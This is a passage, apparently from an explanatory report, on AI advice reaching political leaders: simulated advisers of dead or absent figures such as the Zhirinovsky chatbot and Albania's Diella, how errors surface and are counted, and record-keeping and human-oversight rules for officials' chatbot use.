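More time did not reliably lead to better checking. Deloitte and the department had months but missed false references that a library search would have exposed. Officials caught the error about the ship when aircraft were already in the air, by going back to the underlying intelligence. The prospect of boarding a Chinese vessel may have frightened someone into checking, in which case the same error about a less alarming ship might not have been caught.

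Knowing that AI was used helps only if readers act on it. A label on the ship report might have prompted an earlier check, but some of Central Command's staff trusted Maven too much even though they knew they were using it.

The harm fell mostly on people who had never seen the AI's output. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame lands on the nearest human operator. The term fits the police case poorly, because Guildford, who lost his job, led the force. But he was in trouble for giving Parliament wrong information and for the overall quality of the force's evidence, so the case does not clearly show a leader being held responsible for a chatbot's mistake. It is still unclear whether anyone will be held responsible in the Minab case.

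### Which errors become news

All four cases became public because someone found an error and someone else talked or wrote about it. Undetected errors and good advice don't produce such stories. If an AI system had warned Central Command that one of its targets was a school, Central Command would have removed the school from the list, and no newspaper would have reported it.

The number of scandals is a poor measure of how often AI misleads an office, and a more careful office can even have more of them. Suppose two ministries each have 100 serious errors a year in their AI-written papers. The careful one catches 80 and the careless one 20, and one in 20 caught errors leaks to the press. The careful ministry will have four scandals and 20 errors still in its papers, while the careless one will have one scandal and 80 errors.

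A few cases are almost no evidence of how often these errors occur, because total use is so large. *AI hallucination of Chinese nuclear components almost led to US military attack* (Orland, 2026) reports that a Pentagon representative told Congress in June that 1.5 million personnel had used the military's generative AI tools. One publicised near miss among so many users could mean that serious errors are very rare, or that people seldom check for them afterwards.

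The errors that surface are also mostly ones that outsiders can check, such as an invented reference or football result. Outsiders cannot easily tell that a briefing left out an ambassador's objection or gave too much weight to a weak source. Disasters are an exception, since a destroyed school attracts investigators even if nobody inside admits a mistake. AI may then get more attention than its share of the fault deserves, because an out-of-date database is less newsworthy.

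To learn its real error rate, an office would have to recheck a random sample of all its AI-assisted papers, including those that had caused no trouble. If it rechecked 300 and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 1%. To know whether that was lower than the rate without AI, it would need to recheck a similar sample of papers written without it.

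## Advisers that simulate dead or absent people

A simulated adviser is an AI system that gives advice in the name or manner of a particular person, who may be dead, absent or invented. Several organisations have built AI systems that answer questions about what a dead leader would think of current events. No document records what the leader would think, so these answers can't be checked in the way that a cargo manifest would have exposed the false claim about the Chinese ship, or a fixture list the invented football match.

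### How to build one

The makers usually start with a general model like those behind ordinary chatbots. If the person is famous, the model has already learned a lot about them from its training text, including jokes and misquotations. The makers then collect the person's speeches, interviews and writings. They can train the model further on this material, which tends to teach it the person's vocabulary and manner, or they can store the material in a searchable archive and have a program fetch a few relevant passages for each question. They also write standing instructions, such as to answer in the first person and be blunt. Some add a copied voice and a moving face.

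The makers of a simulation decide which speeches go in, whether a late speech outweighs an early one, and whether the simulated person knows about events after their death. When the simulation is used for advice, the most important decision is probably what it does when the archive contains nothing on the subject. It can decline to answer, mark its answer as a guess, or carry on in character. Carrying on makes a better demonstration, but it hides which answers have no support in the archive.

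Building a simple simulated adviser no longer takes much skill. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lan, of Fudan University in Shanghai. Its 26 participants had talked to simulations of the dead, mostly relatives. They most often used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, and supplied it with memories and verbal habits. An aide could probably simulate a dead party founder the same way in an afternoon.

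### The chatbot of Vladimir Zhirinovsky

Vladimir Zhirinovsky led Russia's ultra-nationalist Liberal Democratic Party (LDPR) until he died in April 2022. In June 2023, at an economic forum in St Petersburg, the party presented a chatbot that imitated his voice and personality, answered questions and made predictions. LDPR said it had trained the chatbot on more than 18,000 hours of his speeches and interviews, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

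That would be about an hour and a half a day from 1990 until his death, which is a lot. The figure comes from the party itself and measures only how much material the makers had. Meduza's *A Russian Nostradamus to rival The Simpsons* (2025) calls the chatbot a primitive model that responds to basic questions using his mannerisms. It attributes the idea to Ilya Gambashidze, one of the political strategists the Kremlin found for LDPR's new chairman, Leonid Slutsky.

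At the forum, the simulated Zhirinovsky called Russia's victory in Ukraine "inevitable". The real Zhirinovsky had been fiercely hostile to Ukraine and had predicted the invasion to within two days. But Meduza reports that he went into hospital with Covid-19 in early February 2022 and that doctors put him into a coma a few days later, which would have been before the invasion. There may be no recording of him discussing the war's progress, so the chatbot's 2023 claim about it was at best an extrapolation.

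There is no public evidence that Slutsky or anyone else in the party leadership asked the chatbot for advice. LDPR used Zhirinovsky's image to win votes, and the chatbot fits that purpose.

### A cabinet of historical figures

Sensay, a company that sells digital replicas of people, announced in June 2025 that AI versions of historical figures would govern an island off the Philippines. IT Brief Asia's *Sensay unveils AI-powered government led by historical icons* (2025) lists a cabinet with Marcus Aurelius as president, Winston Churchill as prime minister, Sun Tzu as defence minister and Florence Nightingale as health minister. Anyone can register as an "e-resident" and propose policies. The replicas debate the proposals in public, and the ones they choose go into the island's constitution.

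This project is publicity for Sensay's product, and its decisions bind no real government. Sensay said it had trained each replica on the person's literature, recorded speeches, philosophies and teachings. The infrastructure director is a replica of Hatshepsut, who ruled Egypt more than 3,000 years before sound recording was invented, so its opinions on roads and sewers must come almost entirely from the general model and the company's instructions.

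The cabinet also shows that an accurate simulation can give bad advice. For much of her career, Nightingale rejected the idea that diseases spread by contagion. A faithful replica would therefore give dangerous advice in an epidemic, while one with modern medical knowledge would give advice she might have disputed. A health minister would get better advice from an ordinary chatbot or a doctor.

### Virtual foreign leaders at the CIA

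The CIA spent about two years developing a tool that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The tool helps with the agency's long-standing work of profiling leaders and predicting their behaviour. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised it as an example of fast and cheap development, but the article gives no figures on its accuracy.

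Analysts can at least measure the accuracy of a simulated leader when the real leader is still alive. They could ask a simulated president 100 questions about the next month, such as whether the president will attend a summit or recall an ambassador, and score the answers when the month ends. They could also have an ordinary model answer the same questions without imitating anyone, and compare the scores. If the ordinary model did as well, the imitation would not be making the forecasts more accurate.

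A simulation might do worse than an ordinary forecast when a leader is bluffing. A president who wants to frighten a neighbour may threaten war in every speech. A simulation built from those speeches will probably sound sincere about the threat, because the president sounds sincere in them. Analysts could correct for this with intercepted private conversations, if they have any.

Another risk is that a chat with a convincing imitation could leave as vivid an impression as a real meeting. Yarhi-Milo found that such impressions sway political leaders.

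Of the projects described here, this tool is probably the one used closest to a head of government, since CIA analysts write for the president and senior officials. But there is no public record of a simulated leader's answer reaching any of them or changing an assessment.

### Diella, a minister with no person behind it

Albania's Diella is an invented person with a government title. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, a website where people apply for public services. On 11 September that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced it as the world's first virtual minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

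A week later, the avatar addressed parliament from a large screen. According to Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault*, the avatar said that the constitution is about duty and transparency rather than flesh and blood, and that being called unconstitutional was hurtful. A person may have written those lines, or a model may have produced them from a person's instructions, but they did not express a real minister's feelings.

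Kayser-Bril concludes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella, despite its title, isn't really part of the government. He quotes a decree of 19 September in which Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. He also describes Ion, an earlier Romanian "AI councillor" that was supposed to summarise citizens' wishes. Romania's prime minister demonstrated it in a live dialogue that later turned out to have been staged.

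Five months after Diella's promotion, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) cited an IT expert who said there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reported that Rama still expected Diella to help evaluate tenders eventually, but the government had not fully explained how. Diella has therefore held a minister's title for about a year without any published example of a decision it made or advised on.

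### A dead man's statement to a judge

In the clearest case of a simulated dead person reaching someone with power, a video showed an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey addressing a judge. Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in 2021, and his family made the video for the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who shot him. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that the judge gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had requested.

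Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, said she wanted the judge to see her brother as a person, and not only in autopsy photographs and footage of the shooting. She tried to include only what she was sure he would have said. She left out any request for a particular sentence. She also left out any forgiveness of Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have forgiven him.

In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but overturned the sentence, finding that the trial court had made a "fundamental error" by allowing the video and relying on it. We can't tell from the ruling how many months the video added, because ten other relatives also gave statements and dozens of friends sent letters. But if a careful script about a brother's own character was too unreliable for a sentencing judge, a simulated founder's opinion on a war deserves even more suspicion,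 because nobody can be nearly as sure that it is accurate.

### How closely simulations match real people

Researchers have tested simulations of living people, who can check the answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer a social survey as each person would. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own earlier answers. If someone repeated 80 of 100 answers after two weeks, a typical simulation would match about 68.

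A larger set of tests the following year was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues built simulations from people's answers to a long earlier survey, then compared the simulations' answers with those of the same people in 19 new studies. On average, the correlation between a person's answer and the simulation's was about 0.2, so the simulations accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people's answers. Detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

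These results are less contradictory than they look. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a simulation that always agrees will match 80% of them without using any information about individuals, and it will be wrong about everyone who disagrees. People consult a simulation of a dead founder to learn what that particular person would have said, so the correlation is the more relevant measure here.

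A famous leader might be easier to simulate than a survey participant, because there is much more material and the general model was already trained on text about them. Newer models may also do better than the ones in these studies. But the participants had little reason to hide their opinions from a researcher, while a leader's speeches are performances, often written by someone else. Peng and colleagues also found that their simulations worked better for political moderates, so a simulation of a politician as extreme as Zhirinovsky may be less accurate.

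### How a simulation can change what people remember

Inaccurate answers can also alter people's idea of the person. According to SmarterArticles, the philosopher Helena Ward argues in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (November 2026) that false portrayals can enter our memory of someone who has died. Part of what we then believe about the person comes from the system, and at worst the false portrayal replaces our own memories.

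Ward's explanation is that a chatbot presents accurate statements, extrapolations and inventions in the same voice. She compares this with a biography of an author you know well. Most of the book agrees with what you already know, so you believe the rest, and nothing on the page shows which passages are invented. A photograph is safer because it contains no new claims about the person.

In the Fudan study, one participant showed a photograph to a chatbot simulating her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the granddaughter had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up. Another participant described gradually letting go of a father's harsher traits.

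This is evidence that such confusion happens, but not of how often it happens. Li and Lan recruited 26 people through online communities interested in digital mourning, and they relied on interviews, so they could not compare memories before and after. Ward's paper is a philosophical argument, and she accepts that ordinary memory is also unreliable and that imagining a dead parent's reaction can change how we remember them. She thinks the danger depends on design, so a system that separated quotations from guesses would presumably do less harm.

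A political party might be more easily misled by such a chatbot than a family would be. A granddaughter can compare the chatbot's answers with years of her own memories. A 20-year-old who joins LDPR now was about 16 when Zhirinovsky died and probably never met him. If the party's chatbot left out his inconvenient opinions, few new members would notice.

### Why nobody can check a dead person's view of a new event

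Researchers can test how well a simulation reproduces views that the person expressed. They would hide the last two years of a leader's speeches, build the simulation from the rest, and ask it about the subjects of the hidden speeches. They would have to make sure that the hidden speeches were not in the general model's training text, which is hard with anyone famous.

A good result would still not settle what the leader would have said about events after their death. People learn from new events, argue with advisers and opponents, and change their minds, sometimes in ways that surprise everyone. The simulation has to leave these changes out or invent them, so the gap between its answers and what the leader would have said presumably widens each year. A simulation of a leader who died last month may be a reasonable guide to next month, but one of a leader who died in 1965 can't be a reliable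 guide to a dispute about computer chips.

Successful answers to old questions may mislead users about new ones. Suppose party staff test a simulated founder on 50 questions that the founder answered in public, and it gets 48 right because its archive contains the answers. They then ask about a new weapon, which the archive doesn't cover. The 96% score measures how well the system looks up answers and is almost no guide to how well it guesses, but the system would state its guesses as confidently as the answers it looked up.

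A living person can correct such errors. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that would vote on legislation according to its owner's views. Owners could decide how much freedom to give the delegate and step in on particular issues. The proposal has many problems, including how to keep anyone from manipulating the delegates, but an owner who disliked a vote could at least tell the delegate it was wrong.

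### Two teams build the same leader

Suppose a party founder spent the 1990s in opposition and the 2000s as prime minister, and died in 2015. A neighbouring country now offers cheap gas in return for a 20-year contract. Two teams inside the party each build a simulation of the founder and ask it whether to sign.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 400 speeches from the opposition years | 400 speeches from the years in office |
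| Instructions on manner | Be blunt and never compromise | Weigh costs as a head of government would |
| Passage that the answer quotes | A warning never to depend on foreigners for heat | A claim that countries that trade rarely fight |
| Advice on the contract | Refuse it | Sign it |

Both quotations are genuine, and neither team has lied. Each team could also score 90% on the hidden-speech test for its own period. A fact-checker would approve both answers, even though they contain opposite advice.

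Combining the speeches would not necessarily help. If the founder spoke three times as often in opposition as in office, a simulation that gave every speech equal weight would lean towards the opposition years. Most people would give more weight to later views, but the first team could reply that the founder's real convictions were the early ones, before the compromises of office. Historians argue about such questions, but here a programmer would have settled the matter by choosing which files to include, and the chairman might never know a choice had been made.

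A large archive gives the makers even more freedom. A source close to LDPR's leadership told Meduza that Zhirinovsky was like *The Simpsons*, because "you can find a prophecy from him for any situation". If a politician makes 1,000 specific predictions, each with a 2% chance of coming true by luck, about 20 will come true. A party that publicises those 20 and leaves out the other 980 can make almost anyone look like a prophet. Zhirinovsky's forecast about Ukraine was remarkable, but the same selection may have helped make it famous. The forecast is also no reason to trust predictions a chatbot makes in his voice.

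### Borrowed authority

When an AI model answers in a founder's name, people who trust the founder may trust its answers before the model has been shown to be reliable. Meduza cites an April 2025 poll by VTsIOM, a pollster with links to the Kremlin, in which 95% of LDPR's supporters said they trusted Zhirinovsky. Slutsky, the party's leader, had finished last in the presidential election a year earlier with the slogan "Zhirinovsky's mission lives on". That gave him an obvious reason to have a simulation of Zhirinovsky speak for the party.

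President Lee's opponents could easily match the authority he gained from Gemini, because they could ask it too. Only the party, however, can offer an official simulation of its founder. An opponent could build a rival simulation, but the party would call it a fake, and most members would probably believe the party.

A simulated founder's authority could also keep staff from objecting. An aide who thinks the gas contract is a mistake can tell the chairman so, but if the simulated founder has just recommended signing it, the aide also has to contradict someone the party reveres. An experiment could measure this by giving party members the same bad advice from the simulated founder, an ordinary chatbot or a colleague, and comparing how many follow it in each case.

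### Consent

Living people can object when their likeness is used in ways they did not agree to, as Anila Bisha, the Albanian actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has done. According to her court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed the use of her image and voice on e-Albania for one year. She learned from a television announcement that her double had become a minister. Shehu reports that Bisha sued the government in early 2026 for €1 million in damages. The government says the claim has no basis.

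Bisha's lawyer argues that the contract covered a single purpose. The dispute seems to be mainly about that purpose, because the avatar entered parliament well within the contract's one-year term. Answering questions about public services is very different from speaking for a government. Strangers began to call Bisha "Minister Diella". Mark Marku, a lecturer in journalism, told Shehu that people who license their image do not also sell their personality.

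A dead leader can't object to being simulated, so someone else has to decide whether a simulation is acceptable. Families know the person best, but they have wishes of their own. Stacey Wales seems to have been unusually scrupulous about keeping hers separate. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist at Harvard, objected that people are never completely predictable, and that scripting their words treats them as if they were, however sure the living are of what they would have said.

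Leaders could consent to being simulated before they die and set conditions, for example that the simulation may quote only published speeches, must refuse questions about later events, and must shut down after ten years. Such conditions would protect a leader's reputation better than unconditional consent, but they would not make the advice good. A founder who agreed to a simulation with no limits would still not know what it would recommend in 2040.

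### Control and disputes over succession

Anyone who can edit a simulated founder's instructions can change the opinions it gives overnight. Colleagues would notice if a living adviser suddenly reversed a long-held opinion, and would ask why, but a simulation can fluently explain the new opinion as though it had never given a different one. Users would need to know which version they were consulting and who had changed it, which depends partly on keeping records of edits.

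Control of such a chatbot may also pass between several people. Meduza reports that LDPR's new leadership parted ways with several consultants, including Gambashidze, the strategist behind the chatbot. Someone who holds no office and soon leaves can therefore shape what a dead leader appears to believe.

The stakes would be highest in a fight over succession. The Kremlin chose Slutsky while Zhirinovsky was still on life support, passing over people who had been closer to him. Several long-standing LDPR politicians later lost patience with their new chairman, who removed two of them from the party's supreme council. No one has reported that either side used the chatbot against the other. But if a simulated founder had been a regular part of party life, the chairman would have controlled the party's most trusted voice along with its machinery. His rivals could have built their own simulation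 of Zhirinovsky, and members would have had to choose which one to trust.

Kayser-Bril has a related worry about Diella. If software helps choose the winners of public tenders and outsiders can't inspect it, someone could alter the code or corrupt its training data to favour a particular bidder, leaving little trace. Kayser-Bril wrote two weeks after the announcement and had to guess how the system would work. The government has since said that Diella's decisions will be auditable.

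Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders. IntelliNews reports that Diella's own development was not among the affected contracts, and the investigation is continuing. Even if a court clears everyone, an AI minister can be incorruptible only if the people who program it are.

### An adviser that nobody can question, dismiss or punish

Albania's opposition Democratic Party challenged Diella in court, and judges were due to rule on 2 June 2026 on whether Diella was constitutional. The party argued, among other things, that a mechanism cannot take responsibility for its choices, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*.

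Rama's decree partly answers this by naming a human being who is responsible. But an ordinary minister is a second person who can refuse to sign a corrupt contract, resign in public, give evidence against the prime minister or go to prison. With Diella there is no second person, because the prime minister both appoints the minister and answers for it. Startmag reports that Rama has praised Diella's loyalty and jokingly called it "my daughter", but loyalty is less desirable in a minister whose job would be to stop the government from misusing public money.

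Questioning a simulated founder may achieve little. If a user asks why it recommends the gas contract, it will give reasons, but these are more output from the same model and can't include what the founder privately knew. It would be better to question the person who chose the speeches and wrote the instructions, because that person can explain what they left out and can lose their job if they left it out dishonestly.

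Switching off a simulated founder is technically easy but may be politically difficult. A chairman can sack an aide for bad advice, but switching off the founder after an unwelcome answer would look disrespectful. The chairman would be more likely to have someone quietly change the system's instructions, which is worse because the founder would then appear to agree with the chairman.

### What would the founder have done?

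People have always asked what the dead would think, without any help from software. Judges ask what a constitution's framers meant, and Christians ask what Jesus would do. Politicians can also attribute convenient opinions to the dead without software. At a party convention in December 2024, Slutsky said that Zhirinovsky had always rejected the idea that LDPR was a one-man show, although the party's campaigns had revolved entirely around Zhirinovsky.

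On this view, a simulation could even improve matters, because it could search every speech in seconds and find the passage that contradicts the chairman. A courtier who claims to know the founder's mind usually has personal ambitions, and party members can't inspect the courtier's memory as they could a published archive. Imagining how an admired person would see a problem may also help a leader notice a consideration that everyone in the room has missed.

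These benefits come mostly from the archive and from the exercise of imagination, and neither requires a system to speak as the dead person. A search tool could return dated quotations from the archive, and a leader could ask for the best case the founder might have made on each side.

A simulation that speaks as "I" is harder to disagree with. When Slutsky tells a convention what Zhirinovsky believed, the audience can see who is making the claim and why, but a chatbot that makes the same claim in Zhirinovsky's voice hides the person behind it. A leader can test the effect of the first person by rewriting the answer. "I would sign the contract" becomes "A program that our strategist built from 400 speeches predicts that he would have signed the contract." If the advice now seems much weaker, it was persuasive mostly because of the name attached to it.

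### What the law forbids

Russia adopted a ban on using dead people's likenesses in election campaigns. Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026) reported the final vote in April. All the parties in the lower house of parliament except the Communists supported the bill at its first reading, according to www1.ru's *Neuro-Zhirinovsky will not be allowed to campaign in elections*. They included LDPR, which may have backed a bill that threatened its own founder's chatbot because the party depends so heavily on the Kremlin.

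President Putin signed a law on 2 May 2026 that prohibits campaigners from using AI-generated images and voices of real, invented or dead people without those people's written consent, according to www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (2026). Candidates may still use digital versions of themselves, and parties may use AI versions of their candidates. The consent must come from an adult Russian citizen, which seems to rule out simulating dead people unless they gave written consent before they died.

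Election officials in the Tyumen region soon applied the law to 20,000 Communist Party campaign newspapers that carried an ordinary photograph of a Lenin monument. Meduza's *Russian region bars Communist Party from using Lenin in campaign materials* (2026) describes this as apparently the first time anyone had enforced the ban. The regional election commission said that no image of a dead person, "whether a monument or a painting", could legally appear in campaign materials.

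The party reprinted the newspaper for 52,000 roubles, with a picture of its regional leader in place of the monument. It had been the only party to oppose the bill at its first reading, and it was the first that officials used it against. *Коммунистам запретили гордиться мертвым вождем* (Салов, 2026) quotes the political analyst Konstantin Kalachev, who called the decision formally correct but in substance a mockery. Kalachev pointed out that, on this reading, the ban could cover almost any statue of a historical figure and would cut parties off from their forebears.

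The law does not seem to have removed Zhirinovsky from politics. In October 2026, after the parliamentary elections, *Years After His Death, Vladimir Zhirinovsky Lives Rent-Free in Russians’ Heads* (Ivkina, 2026) reported that his party still campaigned on his image. Officials may have enforced the ban unevenly, or some of the party's material may fall outside the legal definition of campaigning.

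Outside elections, the main legal question is who may profit from a dead person's likeness. New York now requires consent from the heirs or executors before commercial use of a dead person's name, voice, image or likeness, according to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) notes that the federal government might challenge the law under President Trump's order against state AI regulation, or might decide that the order doesn't cover likeness rights.

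Russian civil law likewise leaves heirs some discretion over the images of dead actors in films and advertising. Lawmakers have yet to develop legal protection for the voice, according to *The Use of Digital Images of Deceased Actors in Films* (2026). Bisha's case depends on data-protection law, which Albania has aligned with the European Union's. The EU's main data-protection regulation does not apply to dead people, so a dead actor's family could not bring the same claim under it.

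Rules that give heirs control of a dead party founder's likeness could produce strange results. Zhirinovsky's son was once a possible successor, but he fell out of favour in 2021 and changed his name. Under such rules, an estranged son could block the party's simulation of its founder or license one to its rivals.

All these rules concern what the public sees or what a company sells, so they don't cover a chairman who privately asks a simulated founder whether to sign the gas contract. The Russian ban would stop the party from putting the founder's answer on a poster, but the chairman could still act on that answer.

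## Records, rules and checks for AI advice

When a party chairman acts on a private chat with a simulated founder, or a president acts on one with an ordinary chatbot, nobody else can judge the advice unless someone keeps a record of it. A record lets other people find mistakes later, though it can't stop a leader from following bad advice. A leader who expects others to check the record may also take more care.

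### Who owns a president's prompts?

On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to President Trump about a report that he had asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. They argue that when the president, his staff or his advisers prompt any chatbot as part of their official duties, the prompts and answers belong to the United States and the White House must preserve them (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

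They object that Trump consulted an error-prone chatbot but not Congress, and that unsecured chats could reveal military plans. They also argue that a chatbot's owner can adjust its answers to suit his agenda, citing Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, after Musk had changed it to be less "politically correct".

Their legal argument depends on the Presidential Records Act of 1978. A presidential record is documentary material that the president, his immediate staff or his advisers in the Executive Office create or receive during activities that "relate to or have an effect upon" their official duties. Documentary material includes electronic recordings, according to the statute's text on govinfo. A chatbot conversation seems to fit easily, since the president creates the prompt and receives the answer. The Act excludes purely private material, so the White House might argue that Trump's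 questions about his legacy were personal, but it could hardly argue this about questions on the capture of a foreign president.

Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing, by 5 p.m. on 11 November, about Trump's use of AI, the security safeguards, any limits on entering classified information, and whether outside companies could see the conversations. AFP reports that an official told Politico the administration preserves all records required by law. No fuller reply seems to have become public. Before the November midterms, Cortellessa (2026) noted in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* that both men would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House. As chairs, they could issue subpoenas.

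The official's answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because the administration disputes that the law binds it. On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Act was unconstitutional. The next day, a memo from the White House counsel told staff to keep most work material anyway, but text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or contained unique information. The memo also encouraged staff to write up their texts in emails or memos instead of saving them, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), a statement by one of the groups that sued. If staff treated chatbot conversations the same way, an investigator would lose the exact wording of the prompt, which can determine the answer.

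In May, Judge John Bates found the Presidential Records Act likely constitutional and ordered White House staff to comply. The order does not bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance (Roll Call, *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act*, 2026). The government appealed, and the appeals judges questioned it sharply in October (Hallas, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, 2026). They do not seem to have ruled yet.

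Bates's opinion in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) identifies three kinds of record at particular risk: electronic records on personal devices, records that the president or vice president creates, and records that the president discards. If a president questioned a chatbot on a personal phone and then deleted the chat, that chat would fall into all three categories. The law therefore protects an aide's prompts on an official laptop much better than the president's own prompts.

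### Keeping records and releasing them

British freedom-of-information law works much faster, and the public saw Peter Kyle's questions to ChatGPT while he was still technology secretary. A department normally has 20 working days to answer a request, so the public may see a minister's chats in time to influence the decision. Americans usually have to wait five years after a president leaves office, and the president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years after leaving. If Trump serves until January 2029, some of his chats could stay closed until 2041, although Congress might get them sooner.

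However, the British law covers only information that a department holds. Officials commit an offence if they delete a chat to keep it from someone who has requested it, but not if they delete it before anyone asks. Departments can also withhold material about policies they are still developing. A stronger rule would combine the American duty to preserve records with the British deadline for releasing them.

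Either kind of rule may push leaders to use private phones or ask an aide to do the typing. Even a full transcript wouldn't show what the leader thought before opening the chatbot. No experiments seem to have tested whether record-keeping makes leaders judge AI advice better, so the main argument for it is that it helps investigators.

### The EU's oversight rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent mistakes by requiring suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on the output automatically, which the article calls automation bias.

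The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses it covers. (AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028.)

The EU AI Act's safeguards against automation bias would rarely apply to a minister's chatbot. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as policing, border control, hiring and access to public benefits, and advising a minister on sanctions isn't among them. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A caseworker deciding on someone's housing benefit may therefore have more legal protection from automation bias than a minister deciding whether to join a war.

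Awareness may not help much. Knowing more about AI did not clearly protect people in the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, and neither did seeing an AI label on flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and makes a broader case against such rules. He argues that governments permit doubtful systems on condition that a person oversees them, but that people oversee them badly, following wrong advice and overruling correct advice. The requirement then makes a poor system look safe, and the overseer takes the blame when the system fails.

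Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a system, that the system suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public could then review and reject it.

One reply is that oversight fails when governments set it up badly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. A minister has the power but may lack the facts, and one who badly wants a plan approved may also lack the right intentions. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, for example by having several people decide together.

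These replies show that human oversight can work, as it did when officials called off the interception of the Chinese ship. But they don't refute Green's main point, that a ministry relying on oversight should have to prove it works. If a ministry defends an AI system by saying "the minister always decides", it should be able to show how often its ministers catch errors planted in their briefings. Green's remedy is much better suited to software that a ministry buys than to a chatbot that a minister opens on a phone, because nobody formally adopts the chatbot.

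### Guidelines for officials

The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles, one of which is meaningful human control at the right stages. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and to provide human oversight. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. This definition would seldom cover a leader's chat with an AI system, since the leader can nearly always name another basis for the decision. The memorandum also excludes national-security systems. Sweden's digital-government and data-protection agencies issued joint guidelines in January 2025 on how public bodies should use generative AI, with much of the emphasis on legal compliance and data protection.

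All of these are aimed at organisations and their staff. An official who ignores them may have to answer to a manager, but a prime minister does not have one.

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, AlgorithmWatch's guidelines of June 2026, Helming and Marsh complain that existing guidance often tells people to check a chatbot's output without saying what to look for beyond false facts and obvious bias. They propose a fuller procedure for any use that could affect an office's goals, options or trade-offs. The office names one person to own the work and another to check it. The owner challenges the chatbot's answers and keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the office accepted, and which other ways of framing the issue were considered. If the record shows no sign of a real challenge, the checker sends the work back.

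In their worked example, an official who has to brief a minister on traffic congestion lists the groups affected and the main trade-offs before opening a chatbot, and sends the list to a manager. Later additions are marked as such. The manager then has a dated record of what the official thought before using the chatbot. Most of the reported cases of leaders using chatbots have no such record.

The guidelines also suggest tests that officials can run, such as asking the question again for a different audience to see whether the recommendation changes, or having the chatbot rate an argument without telling it who made the argument. Colleagues who get similar answers from chatbots should not count this as independent agreement.

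Naming an owner should help when everyone assumes someone else has checked the work, and the record should help when caveats disappear between drafts. Helming and Marsh recognise that the checker may rubber-stamp the work, so they recommend withholding approval until the checker has seen the prompts, the checks and the changes. But a hurried aide could quickly have a chatbot invent a convincing record. The procedure is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether offices that follow it make fewer mistakes.

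### Deciding before seeing the advice

Experiments have tested simpler steps that make people think before they accept an answer, which psychologists call "cognitive forcing." In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these steps reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation at once, but they did not eliminate it. The steps that worked best were also the least popular, and a president, unlike many civil servants, can have them turned off.

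In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool to test whether the order of decisions matters. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so the step made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. It didn't slow them down, but they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

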